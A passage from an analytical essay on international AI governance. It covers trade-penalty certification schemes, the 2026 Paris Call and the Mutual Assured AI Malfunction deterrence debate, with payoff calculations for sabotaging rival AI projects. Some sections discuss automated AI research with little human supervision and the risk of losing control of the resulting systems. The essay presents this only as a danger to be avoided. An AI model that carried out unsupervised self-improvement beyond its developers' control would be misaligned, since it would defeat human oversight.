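The penalty makes joining worthwhile only once enough other countries have joined. In this example, a country prefers to join if at least five others are members, is indifferent with four and stays out with three. The founders would therefore need another reason to begin, such as an alliance or a recent accident. After that, each new member increases the loss to countries that stay outside.

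The same process can work in reverse. If the scheme has six members and two leave, each remaining member has only three partners and would do better to leave as well. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a few key markets could start such a cascade.

Refusing trade also hurts the country that refuses, so a member might enforce the safety standard on its own developers but keep buying cheap AI services from an uncertified country. If many members did this, the penalty would disappear. The scheme's fifth step is meant to prevent this by withdrawing the certificate of any member that ignores the trade bans. Trager and colleagues also cite a study that found treaties with trade penalties were much more likely than others to achieve their aims.

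Border officials would have trouble applying the bans because they can tell that a car is Chinese but not whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design its brakes. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. Banning direct access to uncertified models would be more practical, except for open-weight ones.

### Countries that could ignore the penalty

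The last row of the payoff table describes a country that its partners cannot easily punish. The clearest example is the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute and whose companies sell many of the best models. If other countries banned American AI, their businesses would lose those models. Europeans objected when Washington cut off their access for several weeks in June 2026, so a voluntary ban lasting years would be hard to sustain.

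Efforts to curb money laundering have had this problem. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest rating on the rule that authorities must be able to find out who really owns a company, but did not put it on the grey list. Congress passed a law in 2021 to create an ownership register, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. A small country with the same record could not have counted on the same treatment.

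Withholding chips works well only for governments that control the supply. The US government can threaten to cut Malaysia off from Nvidia chips, but Malaysia has no comparable threat to make. A few other countries control essential steps in chip production. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures many of those chips. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) counts such chokepoints among the few features that make AI easier to govern than other technologies. But the Netherlands and Taiwan both depend on American protection and would take a great risk by using their control against the United States.

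China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). But the threat of a chip ban has lost much of its force against China because the United States already restricts its access to advanced chips. The promise of renewed access might be more persuasive, but Trager and colleagues expect certification to be only one of several conditions for buying chips, so China could meet the standard and still not get them.

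The scheme would therefore work best for keeping small countries from becoming havens. Singapore or the UAE would lose a lot if the large markets and chip suppliers shut them out together. The scheme would do much less to restrain the United States and China, where companies build most frontier AI, unless both wanted to join.

### Secret development

A government could also join the scheme and get around it. The scheme covers only civilian AI, not systems built under a government's direct authority for its military or intelligence services. A member could therefore move a dangerous project from a licensed company to its defence ministry without breaking the rules. Trager and colleagues made this exception because they expected the serious risks to appear first in private companies and thought military agreements would take longer.

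Including military projects in a common minimum would require inspections that powerful countries have never accepted. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities, but Emery‑Xu and colleagues note that its most intrusive checks apply mainly to regional powers. Hacking tools would be harder to inspect than conventional weapons such as shells, because they work only as long as the target does not know about them. A government that reveals them to inspectors may therefore lose the use of them.

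Emery‑Xu and colleagues conclude that some verification problems may have no technical solution. They also find no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. A government that considers frontier AI essential to its defence may see no substitute of the kind France had in underground nuclear tests.

Emery‑Xu and colleagues also consider other arrangements. Countries that already have advanced AI could agree on how to use it and stop it from spreading, much as the nuclear powers did. Alternatively, one international organisation could do all the most advanced AI work, which would require less intrusive monitoring but take a great deal of power away from national governments. Emery‑Xu and colleagues think it is too early to tell which approach is most feasible.

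Some cheating would still be hard to hide. A data centre with tens of thousands of chips uses a lot of electricity and is visible from space. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one for customers, and whether anyone had tested the new model for safety. Monitoring could therefore limit a country's secret computing more easily than it could prove that the work was safe.

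### The Paris Call

The nearest thing to a common minimum in 2026 was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. French President Emmanuel Macron gathered political leaders and AI executives on November 9 to agree it. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text and lists nine governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies the day after the meeting.

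The signatories promised to build a common framework for testing frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers agreed to have ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. This commitment covers unreleased models, which the EU's AI Act largely does not cover. The signatories also promised to share information about serious incidents, and the governments promised to offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

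These promises cover evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management, three of the five areas where Dennis and colleagues found a strong case for international rules. The text has no specific provisions on companies that rent out computing power, so it does not address developers that train models abroad on rented chips.

The governments also recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". But they did not say who should pay, and in the same sentence they presented the goal partly as legal certainty for AI companies.

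The Call sets no common limit on risk. Developers are to follow safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so a government with loose standards can sign without tightening them. Outside evaluation applies "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which can be interpreted in many ways. The text contains no deadlines, certification or penalties, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked effective enforcement.

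The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Call. Stanciuc reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, which suggests that the US government wanted to hear what the others were planning without being bound by it. Some of the largest American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, did sign. If they keep their promises, the Call will affect frontier development in the United States even without the US government's signature. But only the US government could easily make them comply, and it has not committed to doing so.

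## The case that military threats would restrain a risk-taking state

Because the United States and China can disregard complaints and refuse common standards, some strategists propose threatening force. If a state threatened to sabotage a foreign AI project that it considered too dangerous, the government behind the project might hold back if it believed the threat, even if it disagreed about the danger.

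### When a threat works

Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening a cost that outweighs its gain. A state with a risky AI project holds back if

chance of an attack × loss from the attack > gain from the project

The loss includes the gain that the attack would wipe out, as well as the damage it would do.

The threat must also be believable, so the threatening state must prefer attacking to living with the project. It does if

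danger from leaving the project alone > cost of attacking + danger left afterwards

The cost of attacking includes any retaliation.

Suppose a risk-taking state expects to gain 40 from a project. If it were attacked, it would lose that gain and suffer another 60 in damage, a loss of 100. A more cautious rival thinks the project has a 10% chance of causing a disaster in which the rival would lose 1,000, so leaving the project alone means an expected loss of 100. If the rival attacked, it would lose 30 but remove four-fifths of the danger, for an expected loss of 50, so it would rather attack. If the risk-taking state puts the chance of an attack at 80%, its expected loss is 80, twice its gain, and it gives up the project.

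The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Rival's loss if it waits | Rival's loss if it attacks | Risk-taker's expected loss and gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 | 80 against 40 | The project stops |
| Retaliation raises the cost of attacking to 90 | 100 | 110 | No believable threat | The project continues |
| The rival puts the chance of disaster at 2% | 20 | 34 | No believable threat | The project continues |
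| The risk-taker puts the chance of an attack at 30% | 100 | 50 | 30 against 40 | The project continues and the rival attacks |
| The project is worth 300 | 100 | 50 | 288 against 300 | The project continues and the rival attacks |

If a rival underestimates a sincere threat, the state that made it ends up attacking, whereas a bluff would only fail. A state that relies on deterrence therefore has to show its rival what it would do, and may have to reveal some of its capabilities to be believed.

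A larger gain also makes deterrence harder. If an attack would do damage of 60, a 40% chance of attack is enough to cancel a gain of 40. Cancelling a gain of 300 takes an 83% chance, and a gain of 3,000 takes 98%. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, calls the possible advantage from breaking an AI agreement "tremendous" and wants a public commitment to punish defectors by more than they gained.

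### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal of this kind is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), introduced in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect rival states to deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt. Their main concern is superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly every intellectual task.

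They argue that a rival could see such a project as a threat to its survival even if the project succeeded. A country with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers might develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond. It might even learn to destroy or block its enemies' nuclear weapons, leaving those enemies defenceless. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that promises would not help much, since Russia would take little comfort from an American assurance that superintelligence was only for peaceful use.

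Hendrycks and Khoja argue that one state could gain total dominance through "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. The United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, but that gap could become too large to close if each generation of models quickly designed a better one. Much of the argument depends on this, because a government would have much less reason to risk a war over recursion if it turned out to be slow or if rivals could soon copy the results.

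People would supervise the AI systems very little during a recursion, so the developer might also lose control of the result. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that this danger would alarm the developer's allies as well as its enemies. A foreign government that threatened the project for this reason would be trying to prevent an accident, regardless of who stood to win the race.

Rivalry makes such an accident more likely. According to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, officials who fear losing to a rival might accept a 10% or higher chance of losing control of AI. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, where the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of a bomb igniting the atmosphere at about three in a million.

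Better safety evidence might not sway officials who consider defeat worse than the safety risks, but a threat of sabotage could. If neither country can expect to achieve dominance, each gains less by hurrying and has less to fear from going slowly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that mutual deterrence slows down both states, whereas a state in a race tries to slow down its adversary.

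#### From spying to physical attack

The responses that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe under MAIM start with spying and escalate through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres, the last resort. A state could also threaten to retaliate in areas unrelated to AI.

The milder responses make the threat easier to believe. In the earlier example, a rival that expected to lose 90 from retaliation would never launch an open attack. But if it could remove 30% of the danger through covert sabotage, at a loss of only 5, its total expected loss would fall from 100 to 75, so it would gain by going ahead.

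But mild sabotage also does less to discourage the project. If it destroyed 30% of the 40-unit gain and repairs cost another 10, the risk-taking state would lose 22 and still gain 18. Two rounds would bring the loss to 44, more than the project is worth. The argument therefore depends on a rival being able to sabotage a project repeatedly or move to harsher measures. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the viability of repeated sabotage among the questions that still need research.

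#### Does MAIM already exist?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say MAIM describes a situation that major powers may already be entering, and deny that they are calling for attacks. They think the ability to sabotage AI projects already exists. Hendrycks and Khoja note that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. They describe security at most AI laboratories as "remarkably lax" and the supply chain for advanced chips as fragile enough for a powerful state to block for months or years. Intelligence agencies also routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare ways to disrupt it.

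Events in 2026 support the point about ordinary work. In August, the US Justice Department and FBI announced they had seized internet domains used by hackers whom they accused of working for China and targeting critical infrastructure. China's foreign ministry called the accusation baseless. According to *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), the ministry also accused the US National Security Agency of attacking China's National Time Service Center and preparing for more destructive operations. Each government evidently believes the other is preparing to sabotage its infrastructure, although neither accusation concerned an AI project.

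Deterrence takes more than the ability to sabotage a project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that a state must also have the will to act, and must tell its rival clearly which activity would provoke a response. Washington and Beijing do not appear to have exchanged any such warnings about AI research. If one of them began a recursion now, it would have to guess how the other would respond. The claim that MAIM already exists is therefore much better supported for the ability to attack than for the restraint this ability is supposed to produce.

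#### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry that, without preparation, frightened governments would attack too early or misread each other's intentions. They and Khoja propose several ways to reduce that danger:

- agree on an order of responses, so that a small act of sabotage does not look like the opening of a war
- say which projects would provoke sabotage, and keep discussing where the line lies
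- build large AI data centres far from cities
- avoid fortifying AI projects so heavily that only a violent attack could stop them
- let rivals check on projects, for example through chips that can prove their location and AI systems that help inspect data centres

Recursion is the clearest of the proposed lines. It also separates the work that the threats are meant to deter from the ordinary use of AI in business, which a rival would have much less reason to attack. But observers would have to tell AI systems that conduct research alone from those that help human researchers, and the two might look much the same from outside. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* develops this objection.

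The advice against heavy fortification conflicts with ordinary security, including the EU AI Act's duty to protect the most capable models against theft. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes the standoff as needing security strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough for a rival state to watch the project and sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very hard to hack or secretly damage, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of missiles, a situation it calls "dangerously unstable".

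Sabotage would threaten the AI project itself, unlike the trade bans that Trager and colleagues propose, so it could matter even to a country that does not need foreign chips or markets. Hendrycks and Khoja also see deterrence as a route to an agreement, because wary states will not accept a halt to development unless they can detect cheating and stop it. They want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to a system with more reliable verification. Inspections could eventually replace much of the spying.

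### Who would set the limit

Threats of force could reverse the unilateralist's curse, in which the government most eager to pursue a project decides for everyone. If several states could each stop a project, the most cautious of them would in effect set the limit for all.

The limit would usually be looser than that state's own rules, because attacking is expensive. In the example, the cautious rival would lose 1,000 in a disaster, and an attack would remove four-fifths of the danger. If attacking a great power costs it 30, the rival attacks only when

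0.8 × chance of disaster × 1,000 > 30

This means a chance above 3.75%. The rival might forbid its own companies to run a 0.1% risk and still tolerate a foreign project with a 3% risk. A government willing to accept a 5% risk would only have to lower its limit to 3.75%.

A weak country has fewer ways to retaliate. If the rival lost 4 instead of 30 by attacking it, the rival would attack once the chance of disaster rose above 0.5%. Small countries that hosted risky development would therefore face a much stricter limit on risk than great powers, even though an accident in either could do the same damage.

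This would help to close off havens, but force is least needed there, because countries such as Singapore and Malaysia already have reason to fear losing American chips. A weak host may also have a strong protector. If an American company owned the data centre, an attacker would have to consider how the United States would respond, and the cost of attacking might be closer to 30 than to 4.

Military threats could add the most restraint on the great powers, because other methods barely affect them. Only a few states could make such a threat believable. Australia or Britain might be terrified of an American AI project, but attacking their main ally would harm them too much for the threat to be believed. Most countries would therefore have no say in how much risk was allowed, even though a loss of control over AI would endanger all of them.

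The threat could also come from a state with a weak AI industry. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that such a state, Russia for example, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. It would have few AI projects of its own to lose if its victim responded in kind, so the "mutual" in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction applies less to Russia than to the United States and China.

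Giving the most cautious state a veto also means that one government's mistake could deprive the world of a useful technology or lead to an attack. If five states each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe project intolerable, the chance of at least one such mistake is 41%.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine in which two countries each have nuclear weapons that can survive the other's first strike, so an attacker can expect devastating retaliation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) explains that planners have long considered a strike to cripple the enemy's nuclear forces before it can use them. A large lead in AI might make such a strike feasible, which is one reason a nuclear power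 would fear falling behind.

| Question | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What does the threat answer? | A nuclear attack | Research that might give a rival dominance or escape its control |
| What would the threatening state do? | Retaliate | Disrupt the project before it succeeds |
| What keeps the standoff stable? | Weapons that survive an attack | AI projects that remain open to attack |
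| How would a state know that its rival had crossed the line? | The attack would be obvious | Through spying or inspection |

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the structures are different. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons, which is a better guide to what MAIM would involve. They call this "preemption", but that word usually means striking an enemy who is about to attack. An attack on a laboratory that might produce a decisive weapon in a year or two is preventive, meant to stop a rival from acquiring a capability.

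A government can comply with nuclear deterrence every day by doing nothing, since it only has to refrain from something extraordinary. Complying with MAIM would require it to act more often, because it would have to stop work that its companies are already doing, that earns money and that may look harmless at home. It could violate the limits by accident or disagree with its rival about what they were. The rival would then have to choose between attacking and letting its threat lose credibility.

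It also affects who appears to be the aggressor. The UN Charter lets states defend themselves if an armed attack occurs, and training a model is not an armed attack by any ordinary reading. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is itself coercive and could count as an act of war. They expect opinion to shift as governments grasp the danger. It might, but until then a state that carried out its threat could lose the support of countries that shared its fears.

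One advantage of MAIM over nuclear deterrence is that sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody identifies the saboteur, whereas a nuclear power must know who attacked it before it can retaliate. Covert action also gives both governments a chance to avoid a public confrontation.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw the opposite lesson from the Cold War. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND, they want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient. During the Cold War, weapons that could survive an attack made both sides less tempted to strike first, and the researchers hope resilience would have a similar effect in AI. MAIM depends on projects staying vulnerable, so a government could not fully follow both strategies.

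### Government positions in 2025 and 2026

No government appears to have publicly adopted or rejected MAIM by name as of December 2026. In the *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*, Varun Krovi, director of the center's campaign arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, said that policymakers "must put this strategy into action".

American policy points towards the behaviour that MAIM is supposed to discourage. A January memo from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, repeats the president's aim to sustain and enhance America's global dominance in AI. In the memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. Alignment is how reliably an AI system does what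 people intend.

Hegseth's sentence is an unusually frank official statement of risk tolerance. It concerns the armed forces' use of AI, not the training of superintelligence, and "dominance" could mean only having the best technology. But Chinese planners cannot be sure of that. If they took it to mean a monopoly on superintelligence, they would see the kind of bid that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a rival to sabotage.

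Attacking AI projects has moved closer to being an ordinary subject of policy debate outside government. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the report and worked on national security in the Obama administration, wants officials to consider diplomacy, spying, cyberattacks and even military strikes on Chinese data centres, according to The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026).

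Stokes's proposal is more one-sided than MAIM. It would prevent China from reaching AGI first but would not stop an equally dangerous American project. CNAS also doubts that AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance. If CNAS is right, living with a Chinese AGI would be less harmful than MAIM assumes, and a threat to start a war over it would be harder to believe.

Chinese officials have called American AI dangerous without threatening to sabotage it. In September 2026, China's state security minister wrote that it posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure (Gunitsky, *We’re all going to die?*, 2026). In November, after Britain's cybersecurity agency warned of Chinese hacking with AI, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called for new international rules under the UN (Global Times, *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims*, 2026). Both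 statements were about cyberattacks, so they are poor evidence of how Beijing would respond to an American bid for superintelligence.

Iran made the most explicit official threat against AI data centres. In a CNN interview broadcast on November 30, 2026, its top security official, Mohsen Rezaei, said Iran would target them if President Trump restarted the war between the two countries (Landymore, 2026, *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers*). The threat was credible because Iran had already struck other data centres in the Gulf. But Rezaei was threatening retaliation for an attack, so the United States could avoid it by staying at peace, however much risk American developers took.

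## The case that military threats would not restrain a risk-taking state

Iran threatened to retaliate against data centres for an attack that would be obvious to everyone. But a state trying to stop a dangerous AI project would have to act with only a partial view of the research, against a country that might have nuclear weapons. Critics of MAIM think that threatening to do so would either fail or start the war it was meant to prevent. Hendrycks and Khoja answered several of these critics in September 2025, and some of their answers are more convincing than others.

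### Seeing what a rival is doing

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that the United States and China cannot watch each other's progress well enough to know when to attack. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms and more efficient use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model, which had needed much less money and infrastructure than comparable American models. China would have to watch at least a dozen American laboratories that develop frontier models, some at several sites. A government might also spread false information to make its AI look less advanced.

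False alarms and missed threats could both be dangerous. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares to sabotage what it takes to be a bid for superintelligence, but China is building a national cloud service. In another, American spies miss a new model design and the government responds too late.

Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival has begun forbidden work, and that analysts would notice such work 80% of the time but mistake ordinary research for it 10% of the time. Over 100 years they would raise about four true alarms and nine or ten false ones, so an alarm would be right only about 30% of the time. A government might risk quiet sabotage on that evidence, but launching missiles would be reckless.

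Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that frightened governments would be spying and guessing anyway, and that MAIM at least encourages them to accept inspections. This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not make the threat more reliable, because a state that can hide its work has less reason to fear an attack.

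The inspections are also hard to obtain. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, the threat of attack would give states the leverage to demand them. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, points out that this is circular, because a state can hardly threaten to punish forbidden work that it cannot see. The state could instead threaten something easier to find, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI. The essay describes this as apparently unprecedented, and governments have good reason to resist such blackmail.

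In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps draws a different lesson from the same problem. She argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when governments can only guess at each other's abilities. She therefore wants development to move quickly but openly, with published test results and computing power figures. Openness would help with Arnold's problem, but speed might not, because it would leave less time to check an alarm and do safety research.

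### No obvious moment to attack

MIRI objects that Hendrycks and Khoja's clearest red line, fully automated AI research, comes too late. A model able to do the research alone may be only a short step from one that gives its owner a decisive advantage, so a rival would have little time to respond. Developers also cannot predict exactly what their next model will be able to do, and they can add to its abilities after the main training run. A foreign spy agency would find the model's abilities even harder to judge.

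A developer could also approach the line in small steps, none serious enough to justify an attack. This may already be happening. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that AI coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering, and that this is arguably an early stage of AI improving itself.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that they would use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not said how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Governments can also keep talking about what they would tolerate, and can use a small act of sabotage to show a rival that it has gone too far.

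*Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate over artificial superintelligence (ASI), gives a similar example. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew there would be no response.

These examples show that the response can be vague. But a power grid failure or a drone crossing a border is easy to notice, whereas a government watching an AI laboratory may not know whether anything has happened. A vague threat may discourage a sudden, obvious leap towards superintelligence, but it is much less useful against a developer that automates a little more of its research each month.

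MIRI suggests drawing the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders could monitor both more easily, but the line would also block a lot of harmless AI. The United States and China would have to stop building data centres they are rushing to finish.

### The temptation to strike first

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND published an early critique of MAIM, and Mazarr repeats its main points in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also argued that the threat of attack gives a state a reason to hurry, because it could prevent an attack if it reached superintelligence before the attack came. They feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

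Arnold describes how fear could lead two governments to war. Each expects to be attacked if it seems close to superintelligence, so each considers attacking first. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make a government quick to fire in a crisis. Secret cyberattacks could add to the danger, because a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already damaged its systems.

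Hendrycks and Khoja answer that governments would face these pressures with or without MAIM, and that agreeing on an order of responses could at least help them avoid mistaking minor sabotage for the start of a war. If governments would attack even without MAIM, such an agreement could save lives. But if they would otherwise have tolerated the rival's project, a policy of preparing attacks makes war more likely.

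Mazarr sees little sign that either government is close to attacking. American leaders assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and think using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small and uneven steps, with no single moment when one country could dominate the other. Some gains would take years to turn into real power, because companies would still have to test discoveries and manufacture products.

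Mazarr therefore wants the two governments to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He would also have the United States hide, disperse and defend its data centres, so that an attacker could not expect to succeed. These measures would reduce the fear of sudden attack, but they would also protect a reckless project. He would deal with accidents by making society better able to withstand them, which works for damaged computer networks but not for a superintelligence that nobody can control. His plan could also fail if his forecast is wrong and one breakthrough could give a country a huge lead within months, because its rival might not trust a promise made before the breakthrough.

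### How long an attack would delay a project

An attack can destroy chips, but copies of a model can survive elsewhere, and its researchers would still know how they built it. MIRI expects sabotage to delay AI development rather than stop it. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they could notice interference and return to an earlier saved version. A cyberweapon designed to destroy chips would have to work on different kinds of hardware run by different companies, and the operators could turn off the power while it was spreading.

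The growth rate of computing power gives a rough idea of how long an attack on a country's chips would delay its AI development. Suppose the country's AI compute normally grows 3.3-fold a year, the worldwide rate that Stanford HAI reports. If an attack destroyed half its chips, the country would need about seven months of normal growth to recover its previous total. Losing 90% would set it back almost two years. The delay would be longer if the attacker also interrupted the supply of new chips.

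Repeated attacks may also become harder. One reader who replied to Delaney's review assumed that better algorithms cut the cost of training a given model to about a third each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years, and a government could hide it much more easily. The newest models would still need far more computing power, but a state would not need one to secretly cross a fixed threshold of dangerous capability.

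A threat that only takes away the project has another weakness, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote from Rehman and colleagues. A government that gives up its project loses it, just as it would if a rival destroyed it. So it might as well continue and hope to escape. If the project is worth G, the chance of an attack is q and the attack does extra damage D, continuing is worth

(1 − q) × G − q × D

In the earlier example, the project was worth 40, the chance of an attack was 80% and the extra damage was 60. Continuing was therefore worth 8 − 48 = −40, while giving up was worth 0, so the government gave up. Without the extra damage, continuing would be worth 8, and the government would go ahead even though an attack was very likely. Spending on the project might make giving up the better choice, but it would matter little to a rich state that expected to dominate the world.

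To stop a risk-taking state, the threat would have to include punishment beyond the loss of its AI project. MIRI warns that this makes escalation more likely. Cutting the power to one data centre may look like a limited act, whereas attacking ports or government networks looks much more like war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend money on protecting its data centres, which would leave less for research. It might choose less provocative methods, and if it ignored every warning, other governments would learn how determined it was. These points support sabotage as a way to slow a project down, but they don't show that the threat would make a government give the project up. The delay also helps only if it is used for safety research or negotiation. A developer that has lost six months to sabotage might skip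 safety tests to catch up.

### Models and war games

Formal models from 2025 and 2026 support the idea that states would sabotage each other more than the idea that sabotage would keep them safe. In the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but each country does better by choosing sabotage whatever the other does, so both choose it.

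Root then adds decisive new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a preemptive strike, and each makes the competition less stable. The effect of repeated rounds is a little surprising, because in many other games they help players cooperate by letting them punish cheating later. The outlook improves when Root includes dangers that build up over time and threaten everyone, such as misuse or AI that does not do what its developers intend. These could give both countries a reason to cooperate in stopping the technology from spreading.

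Root's conclusions depend on the payoffs assumed in the model, and nobody knows the real payoffs. War games have a different weakness, which is that the people making the decisions do not have to live with the consequences.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise called Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. In the scenario, American intelligence reports that China has started a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then says it has reached AGI and asks the government for help. Participants had to advise the president on how to respond.

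The participants' advice depended heavily on what they thought AGI would do. Those who thought the first country to reach it would gain a lasting advantage were more willing to consider steps that could destabilise relations with China. Those who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to trade some of America's lead for an understanding with Beijing. They all had the same intelligence reports, so better information about China's programme alone would not have settled the disagreement. Participants also had to judge whether the technical claims were true, which supports Arnold's concern about observation.

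In another game, Intelligence Rising, usually four teams play technology companies and governments such as the United States and China. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments in the game that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to keep the leader from deploying a radically powerful AI system. The game's developers have become more worried about this over time. They also observed that disrupting the chip supply slowed AI without stopping it, and made the situation less stable.

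MIRI's essay reports a similar pattern from other tabletop exercises. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. Its author had not yet seen spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stop development. The sample is small, and the players may have assumed that stopping AI was impossible. Still, the games suggest that low-level sabotage is the easiest part of MAIM to imagine and that a complete halt is the hardest.

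Delaney breaks the argument into three steps and estimates the chance of each one, assuming that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

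Multiplying these estimates, which are one researcher's judgements, gives about 25%. A reader who replied to the review put the total closer to 60% for milder forms of sabotage but only 17% for extreme ones. The gap between those two figures matters more than either figure, because a determined government could endure mild sabotage most easily.

### How nuclear weapons protect the risk-taker

Most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons. Those weapons would protect a reckless project as well as a careful one, because no country can bomb an American or Chinese data centre without considering the risk of nuclear war. Other governments can still sue, protest or threaten sanctions.

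*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* includes a formula for the prize that would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile. If π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's ability to retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of acting, the prize must be worth at least

(I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

Suppose a first strike means a loss of 10, retaliation would add a loss of 1,000, and the state wins the prize only if the strike prevents retaliation. If the strike has a 90% chance of preventing retaliation, the prize must be worth about 122 to justify it, but if the chance is only 10%, the prize must be worth 9,100. Weapons that can survive an attack therefore make striking first very unattractive.

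The same paper finds no such restraint on deploying AGI, because in its model the size of the shared disaster does not affect the decision to deploy. Nuclear weapons discourage other states from attacking the risky project, but the state running it faces no comparable deterrent.

Retaliation also changes when a threat is believable. In the earlier example, an AI disaster would cost the cautious rival 1,000, an open attack would cost it 30, and the attack would remove four-fifths of the danger. It was therefore willing to attack once it put the chance of disaster above 3.75%. Now let r be the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war, and N the rival's loss in that war. The rival attacks only if

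0.8 × chance of disaster × 1,000 > 30 + r × N

The table gives the chance of AI disaster at which each action becomes worthwhile, for a nuclear war half as bad as that disaster and for one equally bad. As before, covert sabotage carries a loss of 5 and removes 30% of the danger.

| Action | Chance of nuclear war | Disaster chance needed if war costs 500 | Disaster chance needed if war costs 1,000 |
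|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 0.1% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Open attack | None | 3.75% | 3.75% |
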